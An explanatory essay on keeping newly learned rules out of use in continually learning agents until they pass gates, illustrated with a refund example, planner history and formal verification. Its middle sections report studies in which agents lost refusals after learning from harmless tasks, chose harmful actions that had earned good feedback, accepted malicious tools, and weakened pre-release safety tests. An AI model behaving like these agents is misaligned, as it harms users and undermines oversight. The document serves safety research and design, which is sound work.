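# Safe deployment of newly learned rules in continually learning agents

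## How a candidate set separates learning a rule from using it

A continually learning agent is software that acts in an environment and keeps changing its behaviour based on what it experiences in use. Most deployed AI agents do not work this way. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model, its instructions and its tools stay fixed after deployment until people collect data, retrain or rewrite part of the system, and deploy it again.

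Writers often call continually learning agents built from large language models (LLMs) "self-evolving". *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the term when an agent's own observations, actions, feedback or execution traces update state that the agent will use again, so that its later behaviour changes. An agent that writes notes it will consult later qualifies, but a chatbot that only looks things up in a fixed collection of documents does not, because nothing it does changes the collection.

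Designers of a continually learning agent can let a new rule affect behaviour as soon as the agent learns it (immediate use), or they can hold it first in a candidate set. The system records and tests the rules in this set, but they cannot yet affect what the agent does. The rules that can affect it make up the active set. A candidate rule joins the active set (promotion) only by passing a gate, which may be an automatic test, a person's approval or both, and it can later be removed from the active set (demotion). The idea is older than language models. In *Learning Sequential Decision Rules*, the learner works with simulation models, apart from the target environment, while a user periodically replaces the rules in service with the learner's current plan.

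### What a learned rule looks like

A rule here is any separable learned item that ties a condition to something the agent should do. An early form is the control rule of a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. *Learning Search Control Rules with EBL*, a slide on 1995 work by Kambhampati, Katukam and Qu, gives an example of such a rule from explanation-based learning, in which the planner analyses why a line of search failed. Under this rule, the planner should reject rolling an object to make it cylindrical if the object must be polished at a certain step and was not polished at the start. The rule removes a branch of the search but does not produce a plan.

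Other rules directly determine whether an agent may take an action. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses learned rules of this kind to build a guardrail, a layer that allows or refuses an agent's actions before they take effect. Each rule has the form r = (φ, d), where φ is a condition on the recorded features of an action and d is either "allow" or "refuse". For example, one rule refuses any action that sends confidential data to a recipient outside the organisation. The scope of a rule is the set of all events that satisfy φ, and a program can check whether a given event is in it.

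The exact scope of a written lesson is uncertain because an LLM later reads and interprets it. In one of the memory designs that *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares, each lesson holds the observable conditions, a recommended behaviour, an explanation of the outcome and the score of the episode. Stored skills are longer procedures that the agent can call again. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, describes skills stored as program functions, as plain-language instructions, and as packages that combine instructions with code.

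Memory, system prompts, worked examples and workflow templates can all change while the neural network's weights stay fixed, as *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains. Learning in the weights themselves is much harder to isolate, because training adjusts a very large number of values together and no single value is the new rule. Li observes that pruning is then no longer a precise edit, and testers have to probe the network's behaviour from outside. The candidate is therefore a whole model version, including everything else the training run changed. An operator who rejects it for one bad behaviour also loses whatever it learned well. Adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, make the candidate smaller, but they still contain no rule that a reviewer could read and delete.

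Even separable rules have to be isolated deliberately. *Always-On Agents* (2026) contrasts today's LLM agents with Soar, an older architecture for reasoning programs that separates its types of memory by design. In an LLM agent, a skill, a fact and the record of an episode are often the same kind of text entry with different tags. A "candidate" tag therefore isolates a rule only if the retrieval code checks the tag. Once the rule's text is in the model's context, it may affect the answer regardless of its tag.

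### A refund rule under immediate use

Suppose a support agent handles 2,000 requests a day for an online shop. Staff approve refunds for a phone case, a mug and a pair of socks, and let the customers keep the items because return postage would cost more than they are worth. The agent learns a rule from these cases: "refund orders under $30 without asking for the item back". The rule would apply to 4 requests a day, or 0.2% of the traffic.

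The rule is wrong for gift cards, because a customer who receives $25 for one and keeps the code has both the money and the card. All three approved cases involved cheap goods, so the agent had no reason to separate the price from the kind of product, and it based the rule on price alone.

An agent that uses the rule immediately will apply it to the next matching request, and to 56 requests within two weeks. Even if all 56 involved gift cards, the shop would lose less than $120 a day, which a busy shop may not notice for some time. Evidence of mistakes also arrives late, because refund reversals, which Yan and colleagues list among the delayed signals a support agent could learn from, come only after the shop has paid the refund. Meanwhile, customers are content and their tickets close quickly. If the agent counts a closed ticket as a success, each wrong refund adds to the apparent support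 for the rule.

Isolation defends against three dangers. First, a rule may be too broad, so that it works in the cases that produced it but fails in others that meet its condition. Second, a new rule may cause a regression, in which the agent mishandles a case it handled correctly before the update. Third, a rule may be planted, meaning that an attacker caused the agent to learn it. This risk grows when changed skills can enter later runs without explicit human review, which *Agent Skill Security* (2026) warns can happen.

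### From experience to the candidate set

With a candidate set, the agent has the same three experiences and may well propose the same rule, but it handles the rule differently afterwards. Chen and colleagues split the process into separate operations. The agent acts, leaves a trace and receives feedback. A proposal mechanism turns the trace and feedback into a set of possible updates, and a selection policy picks one or none. An update step then commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the selected update. In many systems, one LLM call does most of this at once, which leaves no point at which anyone can stop a bad rule.

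A long run is little reason to trust the component that proposes rules. *When Rules Learn*, a study of self-evolving agents for legal case retrieval (2026), examined the rules that its best and worst agents wrote in five successive phases. The median and maximum recall of the new rules (the share of relevant cases that a rule finds) rose and fell without steady improvement in either agent. Both agents kept proposing useless rules along with good ones, so a later step had to separate them.

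On entering the candidate set, a rule needs a record that later checks can use. For the refund rule it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The three refund cases and the staff who approved them | Shows what the agent generalised from |
| Scope | Refund requests at this shop, order total under $30 | Determines which cases can test the rule |
| Version | Version 1, no predecessor | Ties test results to one exact wording |
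| Evidence | Three cases for, none against | Supplies the gate with something to judge |

Li notes that ordinary version control records who edited a file and when, but not which run or test justified letting an item in. Chen and colleagues would also keep the evaluator's version and the alternatives it rejected, since a change in the evaluator can change which rules are accepted even when the proposer stays the same.

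Checks can begin before another customer writes in. A conflict check looks for two rules that apply to the same case but give opposite decisions. In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues, r and r′ conflict when d ≠ d′ and Scope(r) ∩ Scope(r′) ≠ ∅. If the active set already contains "refuse a gift-card refund until the card is cancelled", a $25 gift card lies in both scopes and the checker finds the conflict. If the shop has relied on its staff to know this, there is no second rule for the checker to find. A regression check is then needed, which runs the changed rule set over old cases that the agent decided correctly and lists those it now gets wrong. It will catch the fault only if those old cases include a low-value gift card.

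Some checks use the experience that a lesson came from. Anchor, the method in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), replays the decision that gave rise to a candidate memory in the same context, once with the memory and once without it. This shows whether the memory changes what the agent does, which is useful because a lesson can sound sensible but make no difference. But replaying the refunds for a mug and a pair of socks would not expose the problem with gift cards. Requiring repetition would not expose it either. One design in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* creates a rule only after two episodes have produced proposals with the same conditions and strategy, and three similar refunds would easily meet that requirement.

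### Permission to store and authority to act

Even if the refund rule passes every check that the shop can run on past cases, the agent is not necessarily allowed to act on it. Chen and colleagues define activation authority as the right of a stored item to influence a later decision or action, which they distinguish from permission to store the item. A system may keep a document or remember a customer's preference without treating either as an instruction. Their example is the sentence "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more", which concerns one person when remembered as a preference but could direct many later tasks if treated as a workflow policy.

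Usefulness does not close that gap. The three refunds were useful, and the record is good evidence that they were right. But each staff member approved only one refund, and nobody approved a standing power to spend the shop's money on a whole class of orders. Chen and colleagues count an update as a promotion when it moves evidence from an episode into a more lasting, more general or more action-bearing role. They call a promotion safe only if someone or something has authorised the new role, the limits attached to the original information still hold in the new setting, the system has kept the counterevidence, and the path from the source to everything derived from it can still be traced. A helpfulness score cannot establish any of these conditions. A planted rule could also earn a high score by helping in every case except the one the attacker cares about.

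A system's name for a stage can obscure whether a skill is already in use. In *SkillForge* (2026), a new skill has the status "trial" and becomes "active" after a set number of uses. Those uses happen in the agent's real work, because the library in service holds every skill that the system has not retired. In the terms used here, both kinds of skill therefore belong to the active set. Trial status protects a new skill from early removal, but it does not protect anyone from harm the skill may cause.

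### Testing on live cases

A system can collect new evidence about a candidate rule without applying it. In shadow testing, the system records what the rule would have decided on live cases while the existing procedure handles them. For the refund rule, this means about four log entries a day. In most of them, the staff waive the return and the rule would have done the same. When a customer asks for $25 back on a gift card, the staff cancel the card before they pay, but the log shows that the rule would have refunded the money without cancelling it. The shop has lost nothing, and a reviewer can see which condition is missing.

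The reviewer adds "and the item is not a gift card". Nguyen and colleagues treat the edited rule as new, so it starts without its predecessor's score and the system recounts the stored cases under the new condition. The mug, the socks and the phone case still support version 2, while the gift card is now outside its scope. For symbolic rules, the recount takes almost no time. Checking one rule with three conditions against one event took about 0.25 milliseconds in their implementation. A written lesson would need another LLM call for each case, and the answer might vary from call to call.

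Shadow testing compares decisions, so it misses harms that appear only after a decision takes effect. For example, customers who learn that they can keep cheap items might start to claim more often, but this can't happen in shadow testing because the rule never changes what a customer receives. Limited release, also called a canary rollout, can expose such harms because it lets the rule act on a small share of the cases it covers while the old procedure handles the rest. At a share of 10%, the refund rule would decide about one request every two and a half days. That keeps any loss small, but evidence comes in slowly, and the length of the trial depends on how much evidence the gate requires. Yan and colleagues include both methods in the promotion path they propose for every update, along with replay, regression tests, rollback and continued comparison with the version in service.

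### Monitoring, demotion and rollback

A rule can become unsafe after it is promoted. The shop may start selling a new item that costs under $30, such as a prepaid phone voucher, and version 2 would refund it. Chen and colleagues, drawing on work by Zhang and Zhang, point out that a grant of authority can become stale when the agent or its surroundings change, even if the action stays within the original limit.

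Monitoring has to follow each rule separately. If all four daily refunds went wrong, the agent's overall success rate would fall by 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to miss. Li describes one system, PSN, that reverses a tentative change when success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%. If this test were applied to all the shop's requests, it would hardly ever include a use of the refund rule, because any three consecutive requests have only about a 0.6% chance of including one that the rule covers.

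Per-rule figures also show which rules neither help nor harm. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows three skills through training in ALFWorld, a simulated household environment. The system removed one and retired another at step 39, when the model's mastery of the task had risen from 0.5 to 0.97 and the skill's measured utility was still zero. The system kept the third, which had a utility of only 0.07, but after 310 comparisons its confidence interval lay above zero.

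Demotion removes a single rule from the active set. Rollback restores an earlier version of the agent's rules after someone has found a fault, and it works better than demotion when several rules changed together or when nobody yet knows which one caused the fault. Rollback is possible only if the earlier version was saved. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) describes a lifecycle for skills in which rollback restores a previous staged release, a skill that shows signs of drift goes back for validation, and a retired skill keeps its history.

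Neither measure recovers money already paid, and demotion does not remove what the agent has since learned from the faulty rule. Suppose the agent has learned, after two weeks of quick refunds, to close tickets for orders under $30 without review. Demoting the refund rule leaves this second rule active. An operator can find it if its record lists the refunds as its source.

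## What studies of unchecked learning found

The refund rule was wrong when the agent learned it, but a system can also get worse as it accumulates rules that are all correct. Researchers who built rule-learning planners in the 1980s and 1990s encountered this difficulty and called it the utility problem.

### Correct rules that slowed planners down

PRODIGY, a planner, learned control rules by analysing its own searches. Soar stored a new rule whenever it had solved a subproblem. A control rule saves time when it applies, because the planner can skip a branch of the search that would have failed. But the planner has to test the rule's condition at every decision, including the many where the rule turns out not to apply. The rule's utility U is the balance of the two effects:

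U = p·s − m

Here p is the share of decisions at which the rule applies, s is the time it saves when it does, and m is the time needed to test its condition. Suppose a rule applies at 1 decision in 100 and saves 50 milliseconds each time, while each test takes 1 millisecond. The rule saves an average of 0.5 milliseconds per decision but takes 1 millisecond to test, so its utility is −0.5. It never gives a wrong answer, so it would pass a check for correctness. Yet two hundred such rules would add an average of a tenth of a second to each decision.

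Testing whether a rule applies can be slow because its conditions contain variables. If a condition mentions three objects and the problem contains ten, the planner may have to try 1,000 combinations before concluding that the rule does not apply. Learning the rules also takes time. Bhatnagar and Mostow (1994), in *On-Line Learning from Search Failures*, point out that earlier methods of explanation-based learning from failure can take too long to detect a failure, explain it or test the resulting rule.

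A rule's utility also depends on which other rules are active. If two rules remove the same branch, either is useful alone, but adding the second only increases the time the planner spends testing rules. *COMPOSER*, a method that holds PRODIGY's new rules in a candidate set until they have shown a benefit, therefore discards its statistics on all the waiting rules each time it promotes one.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, say that Soar and ACT-R (an architecture for modelling human thought) both lost performance as they accumulated rules, and that the remedy for both was to forget some of them. They give no figures for the loss, but they expect LLM agents to have the same problem if they keep every skill they learn.

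### The Blackbox study

If a planner has a time limit, having too many rules will slow it down and make it fail on problems it used to solve. A study of the planner Blackbox, probably titled "Are Inductive Learning Algorithms Safe in a Continuous Learning Environment?", looked for such losses. AAAI published it in *Safe Learning Agents*, the papers from a 2002 symposium.

The study defines a safe agent as one whose future behaviour people can predict, so that they can trust their understanding of it. If the agent learns, they must also be able to predict how learning will change it. Most people expect learning to improve the agent, and in particular they expect no regressions, meaning that it will still solve every problem it could solve before.

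The Blackbox planner had done well in competitions before it gained a learning component based on FOIL. This algorithm builds a rule from positive and negative examples by adding conditions until the rule excludes the negative ones. Unlike a rule from explanation-based learning, a FOIL rule only has to fit its examples, and early experiments with FOIL-style learning for planners used ten or fewer solved problems.

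Suppose a delivery truck is already standing next to the parcel in all ten problems. The learner may learn a rule that makes the planner reject any step that drives an empty truck, because no good plan in the examples contained such a step. In the eleventh problem, the parcel is in another town. Every plan that works begins by sending an empty truck there, so the rule eliminates all of them.

The study describes two learning protocols, sandbox and incremental. Under the sandbox protocol, the agent learns apart from its real work, and people can examine the result before they rely on it. According to the study, this is unsuitable where an agent has to apply what it has learned almost immediately, and the incremental protocol is meant for those settings. The number of problems Blackbox solved fell severely when it used the incremental protocol, though the published abstract does not give a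 figure.

It also does not give the cause of the fall. Overbroad rules like the one about empty trucks would produce such a fall, and so would the utility problem if the planner ran out of time. Using new rules immediately may also have made bad ones harder to discover. Once a rule is active, the planner finds only solutions that obey it, so none of its later examples contradict the rule. The refund agent had the same difficulty when it counted closed tickets as successes.

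The result is strong evidence that using learned rules immediately can cause regressions, because Blackbox was a capable planner before it learned. It is weaker evidence for the sandbox, since the abstract reports no run that tested the same rules in one.

### Safety after learning from harmless tasks

Blackbox became less able to do its job, but researchers have found that LLM agents can become better at their jobs and less safe at the same time. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises its past attempts into strategies and reads them when it starts a new task. They built it on Qwen3-Coder-480B and let it learn for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. They then asked it for harmful code, using requests from the RedCode-Gen benchmark.

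Before learning, the agent refused 99.4% of these requests and carried out 0.6%. With its strategies in context, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%. For the remaining 25%, it did not refuse but failed to produce the harmful code. Its willingness therefore changed more than its success rate did. All of the strategies came from ordinary software repair.

The damage in this comparison could have come from the content of the strategies or from the longer prompt the agent had to read. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, separated the two explanations. Their agents had fixed weights and stored experience only from harmless tasks. Web agents learned from WebArena, a set of web-navigation tasks, and household agents learned from chores in a simulated home. The researchers then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful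 requests an agent carries out.

In one set-up, the memory was fixed before the safety test. Across seven models, the attack success rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART, a benchmark for web agents, by 3 to 12 points on the household benchmark SafeAgentBench, and by 2 to 7 points on the web tasks of a third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench. BrowserART has 100 harmful tasks, so Claude-4.5-Sonnet's increase from 17% to 23% is a difference of six tasks and could be chance. But chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern, because the rate rose in all 21 comparisons.

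In another set-up, the agents kept adding to their memory as they worked. As a control for this set-up, Zhao and colleagues removed the stored experience and lengthened the system instructions by the same amount. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | BrowserART: before | With experience | Longer instructions only | SafeAgentBench: before | With experience | Longer instructions only |
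|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

Longer instructions barely changed the rates, so most of the increase comes from what the agents had stored. Zhao and colleagues repeated the safety test every 20 learning steps and found that the rate jumped at the start and then stayed high. No model returned to its initial level, and safety was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

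The number of learned items mattered as well as their content. GPT-4o behaved unsafely more often when it retrieved more entries for each task, even though every entry was harmless. Similarly, planners in the 1990s became slower as they accumulated rules, even though each rule was correct. An operator who examined each entry or rule alone would have found no reason to reject it.

These rates measure how often an agent carries out a harmful request. How often harm occurs in ordinary use also depends on the share of requests that are harmful, which the benchmarks cannot measure because they consist of harmful requests. GPT-4o's rise from 37% to 50% on BrowserART with the fixed memory would mean 13 additional harmful acts per million requests if 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, and 1,300 if 1 in 100 were. The studies also tested research designs for agent memory, on models released in 2025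 or earlier, and products may store and retrieve experience differently.

### Faulty generalisation and copied errors

A harmless memory can lead to a harmful act because it records how to do something but not when to stop. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which retrieved experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and sorted them by cause. In some, the stored procedure was harmless in its original setting but risky in a sensitive one, such as lighting a flame in a house. In others, the agent reused a generic sequence like "open, then place", which is safe for putting soup in a microwave but dangerous for a fork. These two causes accounted for most of the cases in every model.

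Both are cases of faulty generalisation. The record is true and the original action was right, but the agent applies the record where it does not hold. The refund rule failed in the same way when the agent extended it from socks to gift cards.

In the remaining cases, the agent had been unable to produce a command in the required format, and the stored experience showed it how. Such cases made up 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model. The agent had looked safe earlier because it could not issue valid commands, so part of the measured decline in safety reflects a gain in ability. The harm is still real, but an operator could not prevent it by keeping such lessons out without also leaving the agent less capable.

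Feedback can also mislead an agent about what worked. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their feedback, followed by a new query. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude-4-Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the action that had received the best feedback even though it harmed the user or the business. A service agent offered refunds to customers who had not asked for them, because past refunds had coincided with good ratings. A medical agent that had learned to reassure people and suggest deep breathing gave the same advice to someone who had been shot.

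The researchers wrote these histories themselves to contain a tempting shortcut, so the result shows what models do with a misleading memory, but not how often an agent would build up such a memory in real work. Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service conversation, where the memory grew out of the interaction, and observed similar behaviour. They tracked it with ten test queries, which is too few for a precise rate.

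An agent copies an error when it reuses a stored item that is faulty. For example, if an agent writes a tool with a security hole and saves it because it worked, every later task that uses the tool has the same hole. Shao and colleagues report that agents built on leading models created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. Copying can also make an agent's behavior less safe. When Zhao and colleagues let agents learn from a mixture of harmless and harmful tasks, safety declined further if the memory included harmful tasks that the agent had carried out.

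This difference matters for the design of a gate. A reviewer can find the tool's security hole by reading its code, because the fault is in the code itself. The reviewer would find nothing wrong by reading "open, then place" and would have to test it on cases very different from the one that produced it. Adding refusals to the mixed memory is not a clean solution either. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, agents with this memory carried out fewer harmful requests but began to refuse harmless ones.

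### Planted tools

The experiments above involved no attacker, but an attacker who wants an agent to learn something harmful may need very little access to it. Some agents search public sites such as GitHub for new tools, and anyone can publish there. When Shao and colleagues presented agents with such tools that looked useful but contained malicious code, the agents failed to identify and reject them nearly 93% of the time.

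In that test the only safeguard was the agent's own judgement, and the agent rejected about one malicious tool in fourteen. The 93% acceptance rate is not the rate at which attacks would succeed, because it leaves out the chance that an agent would come across the attacker's tool, and accepting a tool does not always lead to harm. The result does suggest that designers should not leave the decision to accept a tool to the agent that would use it.

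Tools are one of several ways an attacker can influence an agent. Chen and colleagues describe tests of whether fabricated entries in an agent's memory can shape its later planning, and whether text from an untrusted source can become an instruction. Such an influence may stay dormant over several sessions before anything activates it. This gives the attacker an advantage, which Chen and colleagues describe as a difference in the burden of proof. One successful route is enough to establish an attack, but a defender who claims to have repaired the agent must account for every place where the planted item could become active again.

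### Why later learning weakens a safety test

Before release, testers give a system a set of harmful requests and report how it responds. Other people can rely on the report because they will use the same system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates how learning after release can change this, using an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware during its evaluation. Once it is in use, people object to some of its refusals, mostly for legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it will come to refuse less often even if nobody attacks it, and the evaluation results will no longer describe its behavior.

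In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe a system's response to an input x as a probability distribution, written here in simplified notation as p(· | z, x). Here z is the system's internal state, consisting of its weights, its memories and its current conversation. In a frozen system, z always has its starting value z₀. In a learning system, z changes to z₁, z₂ and so on, and these values differ between copies of the system that meet different users. A test before release therefore measures p(· | z₀, x), while the responses users receive after t changes are drawn from p(· | zₜ, x).

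A test result from before an agent learns is weaker evidence about the agent afterwards, although the changed agent may be just as safe, or safer. How much weaker depends on how far learning can shift the agent's behaviour. The experiments on stored experience give some idea of the size of this shift. SE-Agent's refusal rate was 99.4% before it learned, and it fell by 45 points after three rounds of ordinary software work. The attack success rate against Claude-4.5-Sonnet on BrowserART changed by five or six points.

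Pacchiardi and colleagues say evaluators would ideally repeat their tests after every learning step, but they consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn often and separately for each user. If a service had 10,000 users and each user's agent learned one thing a day, there would be 10,000 new systems to test daily. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also points out that a learning system may learn from the tests themselves and become good at passing them.

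Testers could instead build up an artificial memory before release and evaluate the agent with it. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that this is unlikely to reproduce a real memory, because months of use leave chains of cause and effect that are hard to simulate. But it expresses cautious optimism that ordinary safety audits will remain good enough for agents that learn in readable text and within limits on how far they can drift.

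Pacchiardi and colleagues also argue that existing monitors, such as output filters, may not be sufficient. They expect filters to keep catching plainly harmful outputs. But developers calibrate their monitors on the released version, so a monitor may miss a kind of failure the system develops later, or raise alarms about inputs it has since learned to handle.

Holding new rules in a candidate set until they are promoted addresses part of this argument. The active rules change only at promotions, so an operator knows exactly when a new test is due. The current conversation still changes the agent's state without a check between messages. Pacchiardi and colleagues also count this as a form of continual learning, and note that long conversations already weaken the safeguards of current models.

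### Safety training and frozen weights

Some writers make the stronger claim that later learning can undo the training that made a model safe. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests late in its development, after it has acquired most of its knowledge. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a last-mover advantage, which safety training loses if the model keeps learning after deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that safety training could be lost because neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn, and the values that produce refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else, with nothing to protect them.

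Shao and colleagues found this kind of loss in models that trained themselves. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, practised on tasks built around its own recent failures. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing sites. Safety scores also fell for every model they tested that had trained on its own generated data. SEAgent is the clearer case because some of those models started from base versions, which have little safety training to lose.

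But most deployed agents cannot lose their safety training in this way, because their weights do not change during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative accepts this and thinks continual learning at scale is still some way off for the most advanced models. It also distinguishes memory from learning, because a harmful document is much easier to delete than a harmful pattern in the weights.

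That distinction holds for repair, but it does not make the safety test valid. SE-Agent and all the agents that Zhao and colleagues studied became less safe even though their weights were frozen. Their safety training was intact, but the stored experience outweighed it. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with longer instructions, the attack success rate returned to roughly its original level.

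An operator who finds such a problem can therefore remove the memory and expect the earlier behaviour to return, as long as the agent no longer uses anything it learned from that memory. This is hard to verify in a live agent. A survey of 683 papers by Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair items derived from a faulty one, or on whether an agent stays repaired once it starts learning again.

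## What can be proved about a rule before use

Repairs are hard to verify in a running agent, so designers have good reason to find faults before a rule takes effect. A program can do some of the checks without trying the rule in the world, by examining the rule itself or simulating its consequences. For a few kinds of fault, these checks provide a proof.

In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Gordon applied such checks to agents that keep learning after deployment. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human. No program can test a law that general, so designers have to replace it with specific properties, such as "never delete a user's file".

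### Verifying a plan after every change

Gordon's agents follow plans that are finite-state automata. An automaton consists of states and transitions between them, and each transition has a condition that specifies which actions cause it. In her main example, a far rover on another planet collects samples and delivers them to an intermediary rover, which takes them to a lander. The lander can be transmitting data to Earth, pausing or receiving, and its next state depends on its own action and the intermediary rover's.

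A plan satisfies a property if every sequence of actions that the plan permits satisfies it. Gordon concentrates on two kinds:

- An invariance property, □¬p, means that p never happens. For example, the intermediary rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting.
- A response property, □(p → ◇q), means that whenever p happens, q happens eventually. For example, after the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive.

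A model checker is a program that searches every state the plan can reach. It either confirms the property or returns a counterexample, a permitted sequence of actions that violates the property. The three machines have 2, 2 and 3 states, which gives 12 joint states. There are also 12 joint actions, so the checker needs to examine at most 144 combinations of state and action. Gordon's checker confirmed both properties, which she doubts most readers could do by looking at the diagrams. Each added agent multiplies the number of joint states, so a full search soon becomes slow.

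Designers verify the plans before release and repair any that fail. Once in use, an agent changes its plan one step at a time, and a checker verifies the plan after each change. If the new plan fails verification, the agent can return to the old one and try a different change, or use the counterexample to guide a repair. Gordon leaves the repair method to later research. An agent that waits for verification before following the changed plan effectively has a candidate set with one member.

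Waiting for a check may be a problem for a rover that needs its new plan quickly. Gordon therefore looked for changes that need no new check and for faster ways to check the others.

### Changes that cannot break a property

Let L(S) be the set of all action sequences that plan S permits. If the agent removes a transition from S or narrows a transition's condition, the resulting plan S′ permits no new sequences, so L(S′) ⊆ L(S). Any property that holds for every sequence in L(S) therefore also holds for every sequence in L(S′).

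For example, if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete "transmit" from its permitted actions without a new check. However, the proof does not show that the remaining plan is useful. A plan that permits no sequence satisfies every property, and Gordon says the learner has to check separately that it has not produced such a plan.

Adding a transition to a plan or widening a condition may permit sequences that nobody has checked. The refund rule is such a change, because it lets the agent refund orders that staff used to decide on.

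In another change, which Gordon calls "stay", the agent remains in its current state under some condition that used to move it to a different one. If there is only one plan, this cannot break an invariance property, because the agent reaches no new state and gains no new action. But it can break a response property, because the agent may now remain in one state forever and never produce the response.

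"Stay" can even break an invariance property when each agent keeps its own plan. Suppose the far rover delivers a sample while the intermediary rover is receiving and the lander is transmitting. Under the original plans, the intermediary rover then moves to its delivering state and the lander moves to its receiving state. If the lander has instead learned to stay in its transmitting state, the intermediary rover still moves to its delivering state, where it can only deliver, because its plan has not changed. On the next step it can deliver while the lander transmits, which the invariance property forbids. The lander's plan contains no new action, so checking that plan alone would not reveal the fault.

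Gordon's results for these changes are as follows.

| Change to the plan | Invariance properties | Response properties |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a transition or narrow its condition | Safe | Safe |
| Add a transition or widen its condition | Needs a check | Needs a check |
| Stay in the current state, with one plan | Safe | Needs a check |
| Stay in the current state, with separate plans | Needs a check | Needs a check |

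### Checking only what has changed

When a change needs a check, the checker can often skip most of the plan. Suppose the agent widens a transition's condition from y to y ∨ z ("y or z"). If the old plan satisfied the invariance property □¬p ("p never holds"), only the actions in z could now violate it, so the checker only has to compare z with p.

In the rover example, p covers two joint actions, because the far rover may be collecting or delivering while the other two machines do what the property forbids. If z contains one new joint action, the checker makes two comparisons instead of examining up to 144 combinations. This shortcut works only with a single plan. If the agents have separate plans, widening one agent's condition can create a new joint transition, and the effects may spread.

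For other changes, Gordon's method searches only from the altered state onward. This saves time if the change comes late in the plan, but in the worst case almost everything comes after the change and the search takes as long as a full one.

One of the fast checks for response properties is conservative by design. When it approves a change, the property holds, but it also rejects some safe changes. The agent then has to try another change or run a slower check, so relying on the fast check may mean losing something useful the agent has learned.

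Gordon timed the methods on randomly generated plans that satisfied the property before learning. One incremental method was up to half a billion times faster than standard verification, the largest speedup she reports. That would cut an hour-long check to about 7 microseconds. Random plans may not resemble those of a working agent, but the result shows that formally checking a changed plan can be fast enough that time is no reason to skip it.

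### Verifying every version in advance

If designers know every change an agent could make, they can check all of them before release. Garrone (2026) studies this restricted case, in which a controller can revise its rules in only finitely many ways.

A controller with ten rules, each with three possible versions, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rule sets, and a computer could check them all if each check were quick. The designers would also have to consider what happens when the controller switches between rule sets. Two versions might each guarantee that the lander eventually receives a sample, but a controller that switched whenever the lander was about to receive one could postpone it forever. A model checker can find this fault if the designers include the current version in the automaton's state, because each switch is then an ordinary transition.

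This approach is unsuitable for an agent that writes its own lessons in plain language, because nobody can list the lessons in advance. Even with a fixed list, the number of possible active sets grows quickly. If 20 learned rules can each be active or waiting, there are 2²⁰ possible active sets, or slightly more than a million. Some properties of a set of rules also hold for every subset, so checking the full set once is enough for those properties.

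### Conflicts between learned rules

Gordon preferred automata to sets of rules because rules can interact in complicated ways that make them very hard to verify. VEPA, the guardrail that Nguyen and colleagues developed at Google and the University of North Carolina, avoids much of this difficulty. Each of its rules allows or refuses a single event, so the verifier does not have to check sequences of actions. As a result, VEPA could not express the requirement that the lander must eventually receive a sample.

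VEPA records each event in eight parts: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. Each field in these parts takes its value from a fixed list. An LLM parser fills in the record from the agent's trace and enters "unknown" for any field the trace does not determine.

When an LLM proposes a change to the rules, a conventional program makes two checks. The first is whether the rule set π is well-formed. This requires every condition to name a field that exists, to use one of the two permitted operators ("in" and "not in"), and to list only values that the field can take. The second is whether the set is conflict-free, meaning that no two of its rules conflict:

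ConflictFree(π) = 1 ⟺ for all r, r′ ∈ π, if d_r ≠ d_r′ then Scope(r) ∩ Scope(r′) = ∅

A rule applies only if all its conditions hold, so a person can check two small rules by comparing them field by field. For example, the earlier rule blocks sending confidential data to an external recipient, while another rule might allow any email that the sender is authorized to send.

| Field | Refusal rule accepts | Permission rule accepts | Both accept |
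|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Confidential | Any value | Confidential |
| Recipient | External | Any value | External |
| Action | Any value | Email | Email |
| Authorisation | Any value | Granted | Granted |

Every row has a value in the last column, so the rules overlap. An authorised email that sends confidential data to an outsider matches both rules, which give conflicting results. VEPA would reject this rule set and return the conflict to the LLM as feedback for its next proposal.

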